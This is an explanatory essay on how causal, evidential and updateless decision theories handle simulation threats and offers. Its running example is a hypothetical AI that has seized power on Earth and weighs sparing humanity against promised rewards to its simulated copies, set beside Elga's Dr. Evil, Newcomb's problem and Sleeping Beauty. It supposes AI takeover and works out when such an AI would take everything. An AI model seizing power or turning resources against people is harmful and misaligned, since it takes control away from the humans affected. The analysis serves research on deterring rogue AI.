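# How causal, evidential and updateless decision theories respond to simulation threats and offers

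## What simulation threats and offers are, and what each theory maximises

A *simulator* is a party that can make a faithful copy of an agent and may try to sway the agent by announcing how it will treat the copy. A *simulation threat* is its declared plan to harm the copy, or something the copy values, unless the copy complies. A *simulation offer* is its declared plan to give the copy something it values if the copy complies. The simulator may have no power over the original agent, who could be on the moon or in a different course of history. The leading theories in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, give different answers about how the original should respond.

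The best-known threat comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter saying it has made a duplicate of him, memories included. The letter says the duplicate is in a replica of the battlestation inside the Force's laboratory, reading the same letter at the same moment. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

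An offer can use simulations in the same way, without torture. Suppose an AI has seized power on Earth and is about to turn the planet into raw material for its own projects. It knows that humans had promised beforehand that, if they kept control, they would later run copies of AIs like this one, up to exactly this moment, and hand over a small amount of real resources for every copy that left humanity alone. Each copy would see the same conquered world that the AI sees now.

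If Dr. Evil knew he was the original, he would throw the letter away, and if he knew he was the duplicate, he would surrender at once. He can't tell which he is from anything he sees or remembers. He also can't arrange for the original to fight on while the duplicate gives in, because the two reason alike from the same evidence and will do the same thing. His uncertainty about who he is and the link between their choices are separate facts. An agent could be quite sure that it is the original and still think that its choice settles what the copy does, or it could suspect that it is the copy and still treat everyone else's choice as fixed. Much of the disagreement between the theories comes from which of these facts each one takes into account.

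Some cases are hard to classify as threats or offers. If a simulator switches off any copy that refuses, that copy is no worse off than if the simulator had never run it, but an agent in the middle of a project it cares about could fairly call this a threat.

The idea seems to have arisen twice, independently. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2004) is mainly about what Dr. Evil should believe, with his surrender as an uncomfortable consequence. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people could deter a rogue AI by promising to simulate it later. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a much later post defending a descendant of the idea, credits him with the AI version. Nelson apparently had not known of Elga's paper, and his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (December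 2007) describes finding it through a link in a comment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave the name "anthropic capture" to the situation where an AI behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward it. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists it among methods of limiting what an AI can do, along with confining the AI and setting tripwires for it.

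### Four theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually use Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, to explain how their theories differ. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it with the standard payoffs in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. An agent sees a clear box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box containing either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a powerful predictor forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing or left it empty if it expected two-boxing.

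An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the procedure as surgery on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent cuts the arrows that lead into its own act, sets the act directly, and follows the consequences along the arrows that lead out.

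An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, the one with the highest expected value conditional on the agent choosing it. If the agent one-boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and put the million in the opaque box. The EDT agent therefore compares roughly 1,000,000 dollars for one-boxing with roughly 1,000 for two-boxing, and takes only the opaque box. The predictor need not be nearly perfect for EDT to recommend this. For one that is right 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues value one-boxing at 750,000 dollars and two-boxing at 251,000.

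If U(o) is the value of an outcome o, the EDT agent ranks each act a by the sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o). The CDT agent's formula differs only in replacing P(o | a) with P(o | do(a)), where "do" marks the surgery on the graph.

Conditional probabilities reflect every correlation between an act and the world, including some that look irrelevant to the choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes a bad option and takes the good one only when cosmic rays have hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the good option, the agent has corrupted hardware and would pay a lot for a reset. An agent that reasons evidentially may therefore treat the good option as bad news, although choosing it does no damage.

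An agent following *updateless decision theory* (UDT) acts on the policy that is best *ex ante*, meaning before it has observed anything about its own situation. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it might observe. CDT and EDT agents, as usually described, are *updateful*, meaning that they condition on everything they have observed and then pick the best act. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem the best policy is to one-box, so UDT and EDT agree. They can disagree when the agent observes the boxes' contents before choosing. Suppose that both boxes are clear, and that the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave the 1,000 dollars behind. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about whether the million is there. A UDT agent leaves the 1,000 dollars,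 because the predictor puts in the million for agents with that policy and not for others.

How far back "before" reaches matters, and so does how the agent judges policies from that point. Cooper and colleagues point to a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent who commits at any time after birth will still commit to two-boxing, because the agent's decisions can no longer causally affect the forecast. The ex ante standard that favours one-boxing in that case is evidential, since it counts the correlation between the policy and the forecast.

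Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented *functional decision theory* (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*, as a rival to both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses as if it were fixing that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the function. *New paper*, the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men worked, states the agent's question as "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" An accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem has in effect worked out the same function, so if its output is "one-box", the forecast was "one-box" too and the million is there. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this link *subjunctive dependence*. Two runs of one function must give the same output, even though neither run causes the other, just as two pocket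 calculators give the same answer for 7 × 8.

This kind of dependence is an example of *logical correlation*, which is any dependence between two decisions that comes from similar reasoning or accurate modelling. It doesn't require a predictor who offers prizes. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical, deterministic agents who cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperation and 2p + 1 for defection, and defects. Its twin does the same, so both get 1. An EDT or FDT agent recognises that both agents will make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets 2. Soares and Fallenstein add that the match need not be perfect. If the other agent makes the same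 choice 90% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperation and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defection.

FDT's attraction over EDT is that its agents do not count the cosmic rays, because the rays are not another run of the agent's function. But to compare two possible outputs, the agent has to suppose that its function returns an answer it does not in fact return, which is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54 and asking what else would then be true. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed yet. So FDT is easy to apply when the copies are exact, but it is much harder to say what it recommends when they are only similar.

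UDT is mostly a view about when to judge, while FDT is mostly about what one is choosing. Their defenders tend to accept both ideas, and the two theories usually imply the same choice in simulation threats and offers. Neither is mainstream, and Soares and Fallenstein themselves describe CDT as the academic standard. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a long-running divide in which most academic decision theorists do not take FDT seriously, but many people in the "rationality community" (a loose network around forums such as LessWrong) do. Levinstein and Soares published their case in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but much of the argument over simulation offers has taken place on forums, among people who already found something like FDT plausible.

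### Beliefs about which copy one is

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which of several possible agents, places or times is one's own. The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, which Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When Beauty wakes, she knows all this and wonders how the coin landed. One answer, *halfing* (a form of the "self-sampling assumption"), keeps the prior probability of each world and divides it among the copies within that world. Heads stays at 1/2, and each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4. The other answer, *thirding* (also called the "self-indication assumption"), gives each situation credence in proportion to the expected number of copies of the agent in it. Each of the three possible wakings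 then gets 1/3, so heads gets 1/3. Cooper and colleagues note that both rules divide credence evenly between copies in the same world. They differ on whether a world deserves extra credence for containing more copies.

The dispute between halfing and thirding mostly doesn't affect Dr. Evil, because he and his duplicate live in the same world at the same time. It can change what the AI with the conquered planet ought to do, because the original AI and its copies never exist in the same world. Either humans lost and there is one real AI, or humans won and there are only copies.

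### The sparing case

We can test each theory on a single numerical example. The AI can give up c = 1 planet to spare humanity, or it can take everything. Before the AI observed anything about the outcome, the probability that humans would win was q = 0.1. If humans won, they run N = 1,000 simulations of the AI at its moment of decision and give r = 0.01 planet of real resources to each copy that spares humanity, to use as it wishes. If every copy spares humanity, humans give away Nr = 10 planets in total. With probability 0.9, the AI won and is real, and nobody rewards it.

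| What happened | Prior probability | Effect of sparing, compared with taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| The AI won and is real | 0.9 | It loses 1 planet |
| Humans won and run 1,000 copies | 0.1 | Each copy gains 0.01 planet; all of them together gain 10 |

Several assumptions simplify the calculation. The humans keep their word, and the AI knows it. No copy can find any evidence that it is a copy, so the real AI and all 1,000 copies have the same grounds for believing "I have seized power". A copy that takes everything inside its simulation gains no real planets by doing so, but the humans do it no further harm, so this is an offer and not a threat. The AI values a planet that humans give it in a world where it lost exactly as much as a planet it keeps in a world where it won, and it values a second planet as much as the first.

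With c fixed at 1 planet, whether the AI should spare humanity depends on how much weight it gives to the possibility that humans won, and on how large a reward it counts in that case. The weight might be the prior of 0.1, or a quite different figure once the AI considers how likely it is to be one of the copies. The reward might be the 0.01 planet that a single copy earns, or the 10 planets that all the copies earn when they decide alike. These choices are not independent, and each theory combines them differently. If the AI is real, the 10 planets belong to a history that did not happen, and nothing it does can bring them about.

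An agent that cares only about its own fate weighs the outcomes differently. Elga's Dr. Evil is an example. Before the letter arrives, he does not care what happens to any duplicates, and the threat affects him only because he might be one. A selfish AI in the sparing case would place no value on planets that go to anyone else. If it is real, it loses a planet by sparing and does not value the 10 planets that the copies receive. If it is a copy, it gains its own 0.01 planet, and the other 9.99 go to 999 agents it does not care about, even though they think exactly as it does.

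## Causal decision theory and the chance of being the simulated copy

A CDT agent that is certain it is the original has no reason to respond to a simulator's threats or offers. In the sparing case, it would conclude that humans lost, so nobody will reward it for sparing humanity, and it would give up one planet for nothing. Its copies in another course of history may reason exactly as it does, but its choice doesn't cause theirs, so CDT gives the resemblance no weight.

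An agent that might be the copy is in a different position. The simulator watches what the copy does and responds to it, which is ordinary causation. So CDT can take simulation threats and offers seriously without any change to the theory, as long as the agent is unsure who it is. (A CDT Dr. Evil who thinks he has an even chance of being the duplicate will surrender, if he fears the torture enough.)

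The same reasoning can lead a CDT agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent. Cooper and colleagues work through the case where the agent has credence 0.5 in being that simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 dollars more than two-boxing. If it is the original, one-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars less. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough to favor one-boxing. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the original to be rich, although the simulated agent will never spend the money itself.

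When the predictor is sometimes wrong, the agent's credence in being the simulation can depend on whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2, whatever the agent is like. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once or twice. A halfer has credence 1/4 in being the simulation, and a thirder has credence 1/3.

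With a million dollars at stake, the halfer and the thirder both take one box. The halfer expects to gain 249,250 dollars by doing so, and the thirder about 332,667. If the prize in the opaque box were only 2,500 dollars, one-boxing would still be the better policy ex ante, worth 1,875 dollars against 1,625 for two-boxing. The thirder would expect to gain about 167 dollars by one-boxing and would do it, but the halfer would expect to lose 125 dollars and would take both boxes.

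### The sparing case

The AI with the conquered planet has the same kind of uncertainty, but the numbers are much more lopsided. Before it observes anything, the expected number of real AIs in its situation is 0.9, and the expected number of simulated ones is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. A thirder divides its credence between being real and being simulated in those proportions. A halfer keeps the probability that humans won at 0.1 and divides it among the 1,000 copies.

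| | Credence in being simulated | Expected gain from sparing | Expected cost of sparing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 100/100.9, about 0.991 | 0.0099 planet | 0.0089 planet | Spare humanity |
| Halfing | 0.1 | 0.001 planet | 0.9 planet | Take everything |

The reward is 0.01 planet in both rows. If the AI is a copy, its choice causes the humans to reward only that copy, so CDT doesn't count the other 9.99 planets. The thirder still reaches the same decision as an ex ante planner, because its higher credence in being a copy makes up for the smaller reward. Its ratio of gain to loss is 10 to 9, the same as in the ex ante calculation, where sparing gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet and loses 0.9.

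A thirding CDT agent spares humanity when qNr > (1 − q)c, and a halfing one when qr > (1 − q)c. The second condition does not include N, the number of copies, so humans gain nothing by running more simulations against a halfing AI. Each copy would still need to receive more than 9 planets. Humans would do better to run one simulation and give its copy all 10. The halfer would then spare humanity, because it would expect to gain 1 planet and lose 0.9. With only one copy, the two rules give the same credences, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) contains a general version of this result. Halfing and thirding differ only when an agent can face the same situation more than once in a single course of events.

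The calculation gives the same result if the AI is selfish. A copy receives its own 0.01 planet, so it has a reason to spare humanity whether or not it cares what happens to the original. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the copy's choice benefits the original instead of the copy.

### Why thirding agrees with planning ahead

The match between thirding and the ex ante sum holds more generally. The result behind it came from economic research on forgetful people. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver is absentminded, so when he reaches an exit he can't tell whether it is the first or the second.

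If the driver must choose the same act for both exits, he can never get home, so his best plan is to keep driving and sleep at the motel. He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

A thirding driver has no reason to depart from this plan when he reaches an exit. He always comes to the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so his credence in being at the first is 0.6. Leaving the highway is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. To value driving on, he assumes that he will follow the original plan if he meets another exit. Driving on is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and he is indifferent between the two options. A halfing driver would have credence 2/3 in being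 at the first exit. He would value driving on at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds in general. If a policy is ex ante optimal, an agent with thirding beliefs who expects to follow the policy at every other decision will find no better act at the current one. Decision theorists call a policy with this property *ratifiable*.

The proof compares two sums. The first is the change in ex ante value when the agent becomes very slightly more likely to comply with a simulator. Each situation the agent could be in contributes the causal gain from complying there, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent will be there. For the second sum, a CDT agent with thirding beliefs multiplies the same causal gains by its credence in being in each situation. Thirding makes those credences proportional to the expected numbers, so the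 two sums differ only by a constant factor. In the sparing case the factor is 100.9, the expected number of AIs making the decision, and in the 75% version of Newcomb's problem it is 1.5. At the best policy no small change can raise the ex ante value, so no single act can look better to the CDT agent either.

The driver's calculation assumes that his act at this exit has no effect on what he does at the other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) identifies this assumption as the distinctively causal step. Piccione and Rubinstein were not sure it was right. They also considered a driver who assumes that he will adopt the same rule at the next exit as he adopts now. That driver's only stable policy is to leave with probability 5/9, which is not the best plan. They found both assumptions somewhat appealing and spoke of a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that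 the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but involve no inconsistency.

A betting argument also supports the view that a CDT agent should be a thirder. Suppose that every time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays 1.10 dollars if the coin landed heads and costs her 1 dollar if it landed tails. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she values each bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars and accepts, whereas a thirder refuses. But on tails the halfer wakes twice and loses twice, so she loses 0.45 dollars overall on average. Piccione and Rubinstein, who give essentially this example, call it a sort of "money pump".

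So does a halfer who follows EDT, because she takes accepting now as a sign that she accepts on both days, and so counts both losses. This suggests that CDT pairs with thirding and EDT with halfing, though the second pairing is less secure. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructed bets that exploit EDT agents whether they are halfers or thirders.

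Losing bets does not obviously show that a person's beliefs are mistaken. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that the halfer's exposure to such bets does not make her irrational. Causal theorists say much the same in defence of two-boxing when someone points out that one-boxers are richer. Thirding makes a CDT agent behave well by ex ante standards, but that does not settle whether the agent's evidence supports it.

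### Copies that are not exact

The theorem covers exact copies, but many predictors and look-alikes match the agent only roughly, and Cooper and colleagues examine how far the method extends. They call a part of the world that is linked to the agent in this way a *dependant*, and describe the link with a *dependence function*, which gives the probability that the dependant takes each act for each policy the agent might follow. An exact copy does whatever the agent does. The 75% predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing.

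Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason in similar ways. Theodora has taken a drug that wipes her memory, and she makes her choice on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates, and 2 if both defect. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, then on each waking Theodora will cooperate with probability

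F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 to 5/6 as p goes from 0 to 1. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations could produce this arbitrary-looking formula. Theodora would follow it if, on each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Two wakings make six simulations, so Dorothea, as a thirder, has credence 6/7 that she is one of them and 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea.

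Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 if she is the real Dorothea. If she is a simulation, it helps only when she breaks a tie between the other two simulations and Theodora also cooperates on her other waking. The expected advantage of cooperating is (6/7) × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2. This is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88, so at either value Dorothea is indifferent and has no reason to change. Certain defection is also ratifiable, because if all her simulations defect, no single one can change the majority.

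| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her ex ante expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

CDT permits all three policies. Only the last is optimal, and the middle one is the worst available to her. The theorem guarantees that a thirding CDT agent can settle on the best policy, but not that the agent will.

The terms of the offer determine how much this matters to a simulator. In the sparing case, the humans reward each copy separately, so a copy's reward does not depend on what the others do, and sparing humanity is the only ratifiable policy. If the humans instead made the 10 planets conditional on all 1,000 copies sparing humanity, an AI that expected its copies to cooperate would still spare humanity. But an AI that expected them to take everything would gain nothing by sparing humanity, so it would take everything too. Both policies are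 then ratifiable, and CDT does not determine which one the AI should expect itself to follow. A simulator dealing with CDT agents should therefore reward each copy for its own conduct.

Game theorists have found the same weakness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that every game with imperfect recall has at least one CDT equilibrium. But *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives a single-player game in which better memory leads to a far worse equilibrium. The paper calls the CDT conditions "perhaps too permissive" and proposes stricter ones, which only the optimal strategy satisfies when a single player has perfect recall.

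### Dependence that simulations cannot reproduce

Some dependence functions don't fit the majority-vote treatment. Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulated acts can reproduce a dependence function only if it is a polynomial in the agent's act probabilities that one can write without negative coefficients. For example, a twin could not use sampling to make herself certain to cooperate if Dorothea tosses a fair coin, but certain to defect if Dorothea is sure to cooperate or sure to defect. However many simulations the twin ran, a coin-tossing Dorothea would sometimes defect in all of them, and the twin would mistake her for a committed defector.

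In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both wakings with the same probability, so she cooperates on each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This square root is not a polynomial in p, so no finite set of simulations can reproduce it exactly. But simulations can approximate any continuous dependence on p as closely as one likes, and with enough of them, CDT permits Dorothea only the optimal policy, which is to cooperate with certainty.

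Cooper and colleagues also propose a more direct method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*. Ordinary thirding counts how often the agent expects each copy to appear. The generalised rule multiplies that count by a weight for how quickly the dependant's behaviour changes with the agent's policy. In the medicated case, they give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora, who acts twice, a weight of 2. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6, and in being Theodora 5/6. The rule also specifies how an act by Dorothea would alter Theodora's probabilities. With these figures, cooperating is ahead by 1/6 whatever policy Dorothea expects to follow, so she cooperates. The method works whenever the dependence function is differentiable, and again the permitted policies always include the ex ante optimum.

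It fails for some dependence functions that jump. A simulator who reads an AI's code and rewards only AIs that are at least 99% likely to comply would create such a jump, since an AI that is 98.9% likely to comply gets nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would lead CDT to the ex ante optimum. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and to its acts in that situation being the copy's acts, and gives none to situations that cannot arise. Their results also assume that different dependants, and the same dependant at different times, randomise independently, and they show that the results need this assumption too.

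### What if nobody runs a simulation?

A predictor might base its prediction on the agent's genes or its record in similar games rather than on a simulation. The agent then can't be a simulated copy, so plain CDT again recommends two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. If a process is certain to give the same answer as the agent, perhaps the agent should treat that process as a copy of itself, however it works.

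This proposal needs a very broad sense of "copy". It would have to count a gene test as a copy of the agent, although a gene test doesn't see two boxes or decide what to do. It also has to cover agents who can plainly tell themselves apart, such as the twins with differently coloured shoes that Cooper and colleagues mention. If Dorothea can see from her shoes that she is not Theodora, she has no ordinary uncertainty about who she is, and a version of CDT that takes account of what she sees will recommend defecting. To make CDT recommend cooperating, the method must give her some credence in being Theodora even though she can see that she isn't.

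The credences are not even unique, because a simulation model of a predictor can always include one more simulation whose result the predictor ignores. Adding it raises the agent's credence in being a simulation but doesn't change which policies CDT permits. An agent facing a predictor of unknown design could therefore justify many different credences that it is the copy. This makes the credences look more like numbers chosen to give the right results than like beliefs about where the agent is. The problem doesn't arise when someone really runs simulations. In the sparing case, for example, the AI knows that there are 1,000 copies if humans won.

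Even if the predictor in Newcomb's problem really simulates the agent, causal decision theory may not recommend one-boxing if the simulated agent is selfish. Suppose that the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as it has chosen, and that each version of the agent wants money only for itself. If the agent is the simulation, it gets nothing whatever it chooses. If it is the original, two-boxing earns it an extra 1,000 dollars. With a credence of 0.5 in being the simulation, the agent therefore expects 500 dollars more from two-boxing, and one-boxing is not better at any other credence.

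The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical, selfish agents is harder still for the CDT agent. It may not know which of the two it is, but either way defecting causes it to receive 1 more than cooperating would, so it defects. If it cared equally about both agents' payoffs, it would cooperate, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. But it would then cooperate even if it knew which agent it was, so the cooperation results from the change in its values, not from uncertainty about its identity.

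The chance of being a copy explains why a CDT agent would respond to a party that runs real simulations and rewards or punishes each of them. Simulation threats and offers belong to this class of cases. The class is much narrower than the range of problems where CDT does badly by ex ante standards, and the chance of being a copy can't help CDT in all of those. Functional decision theory leads to similar choices through different reasoning. Cooper and colleagues point out that under functional decision theory the agent influences both its own act and the forecast, whereas on the simulation approach it influences one or the other, depending on whether it is the real agent or the copy.

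### Binding oneself in advance

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem can also change itself beforehand. If the predictor will examine it next week, the agent can make itself a one-boxer today. This change would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, at a cost of 1,000 dollars, so CDT recommends it even if the agent is certain that it is not a simulated copy. If the predictor examined the agent last week, the same change would cost 1,000 dollars and cause nothing good. A CDT agent free to rewrite its own code would therefore become an agent that one-boxes when the predictor's information dates from after the rewrite and two-boxes when it dates from before.

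*Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*, a forum post, treats this dependence on timing as a virtue. It argues that an agent can't coherently make a decision while also being the object of someone's prediction about it. Binding oneself in advance moves the decision to a moment that the predictor is not analysing, and CDT correctly recommends one-boxing there. The post also rejects probabilities about which of several copies one is, so on its view the sparing calculation could not be done.

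The effect of a simulation offer could depend heavily on when humans copy the AI's code. Suppose an AI knows on Monday that it will try to seize power on Friday, and is sure that it is real. If humans win, they will copy whatever code they find in it on Friday. If the AI binds itself on Monday to spare humanity, it has a 0.1 probability of causing 1,000 copies to earn 10 planets in total, and a 0.9 probability of losing 1 planet. The expected gain is 0.1 planet, so it binds itself. But suppose humans would run their simulations from a backup they saved on Sunday. Nothing the AI does on Monday can alter the backup, so by binding itself it would lose an expected 0.9 planet and gain nothing. It would therefore leave itself as it is.

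On Friday, when the AI appears to control the planet, it may no longer be sure that it is real. If it is a thirder, it will then spare humanity even if it has not bound itself to do so, because it might be running from the backup, whereas a halfer will take everything. In the version where humans copy Friday's code, the halfer can foresee on Monday that its Friday choice will violate the policy it prefers on Monday, so it has a causal reason to bind itself or become a thirder before Friday.

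## Evidential decision theory and choices as evidence about simulators

An EDT agent would bind itself on Monday even if humans planned to run their simulations from the Sunday backup. It can't alter the backup, but any copy started from Sunday's code will reach its own simulated Monday and face the same decision. If the agent binds itself, that is very strong evidence that the copies will too. The agent therefore counts the expected gain of 1 planet as well as the expected loss of 0.9, whereas a CDT agent counts only the loss.

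This works even if the humans never run a simulation. Suppose they will only study the Sunday code, and will give the AI's projects 10 planets if they conclude that it would have spared them. There is no simulated copy that the AI might be, so uncertainty about its identity gives it no causal reason to spare anyone. An EDT agent on Monday still commits to sparing the humans, because it treats its own decision as evidence of what they will find.

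An updateful EDT agent that is certain it has won and holds the real planet takes everything, just as a CDT agent does. Its choice may still be evidence of what the humans would have found in the code, but that evidence no longer affects its decision, because it gives no weight to the history in which the humans reward it.

An agent can be sure who it is and still respond to copies that share its world. Suppose Dr. Evil knows that he is the original but cares what happens to his duplicate. Under EDT, he should surrender if he cares enough, because his surrender is strong evidence that the duplicate will surrender too and be spared, whereas under CDT he should fight on. Elga's Dr. Evil cares only about himself, so under both theories he has to weigh the chance that he is the duplicate.

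### The sparing case and double counting

On Friday the AI appears to control the planet and can't tell whether it is real. Assume that it cares about every planet its copies receive. If it spares humanity, any copies do too. It therefore counts a reward of 10 planets in the case where humans won, and only has to decide how likely that case is.

A halfer puts the probability at 0.1. Sparing humanity then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet and an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the AI spares humanity. This is the same calculation as ex ante. A thirder puts the probability at 0.991, so it expects to gain about 9.9 planets and lose about 0.009. It also spares humanity, but the ratio of expected gain to expected loss is more than 1,100 to 1, compared with 10 to 9 ex ante.

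The excess matters when the offer is bad. Suppose the humans cut the total payment from 10 planets to 0.01, which is 0.00001 planets for each copy. Ex ante, sparing humanity gains an expected 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 planets and costs an expected 0.9. The thirding EDT agent still accepts, because it calculates an expected gain of 0.991 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0099 planets and an expected cost of only 0.0089.

The agent has counted its copies twice, first in raising its credence that humans won and again in multiplying the reward it associates with its choice. A halfer avoids this by dividing the 0.1 probability among the 1,000 copies, which gives each 0.0001. Each copy then counts the full 10 planets, so the sum over the copies is 0.1 × 10 again. In the notation of the sparing case, a halfing EDT agent spares humanity when qNr > (1 − q)c, and a thirding one when qN²r > (1 − q)c.

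A simulator facing a thirding EDT agent could therefore buy the same behaviour more cheaply by running more copies:

| How the AI decides | Total payment needed with 1,000 copies | Total payment needed with 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante planning | 9 planets | 9 planets |
| CDT with thirding | 9 planets | 9 planets |
| CDT with halfing | 9,000 planets | 9,000,000 planets |
| EDT with halfing | 9 planets | 9 planets |
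| EDT with thirding | 0.009 planet | 0.000009 planet |

(The AI spares humanity if the payment is above the figure shown.)

All of this depends on the AI caring about the other copies' planets. A selfish EDT agent counts only its own 0.01 planet, so it decides as a CDT agent with the same self-locating beliefs would.

EDT avoids CDT's problem with offers that give a reward only if all 1,000 copies spare humanity, because an EDT agent doesn't hold the other copies' behaviour fixed. The forum post *CDT EDT UDT* illustrates CDT's problem with a variant of the absentminded driver in which leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. A thirding CDT driver who expects to leave at every exit has no reason to change, because he expects that if he drives on now, he will leave at the next exit and get 0. An EDT driver takes driving on now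 as evidence that he will drive on again, so he drives past both exits and gets 2.

### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

The case for pairing EDT with halfing comes largely from Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), which constructs a *Dutch book* against EDT with thirding. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) restates the construction.

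On Sunday, before the coin toss, Beauty can take a bet that pays her 17 dollars on heads and costs her 14 on tails. Its expected value is 1.50 dollars, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, she can take a second bet, which costs her 19 dollars on heads and pays 6 on tails. If she is a thirder, her credence in tails is 2/3. As an EDT agent, she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts on both days, so tails would bring her 12 dollars. She values the bet at (2/3) × 12 − (1/3) × 19, about 1.67 dollars, and accepts again. She loses 2 dollars overall whether the coin landed heads (winning 17 and losing 19) or tails (losing 14 and winning 12).

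A halfing EDT agent values the second bet at 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $19 = −$3.50 and refuses it. A thirding CDT agent, who counts only the $6 from the present bet, also refuses it.

But halfing protects an EDT agent only if her copies have exactly the same evidence. The relevant kind of halfer rules out a world only if nobody in it has her evidence. Conitzer exploits this with bets that give the agent slightly different evidence on different occasions, although the differences don't affect what she should do.

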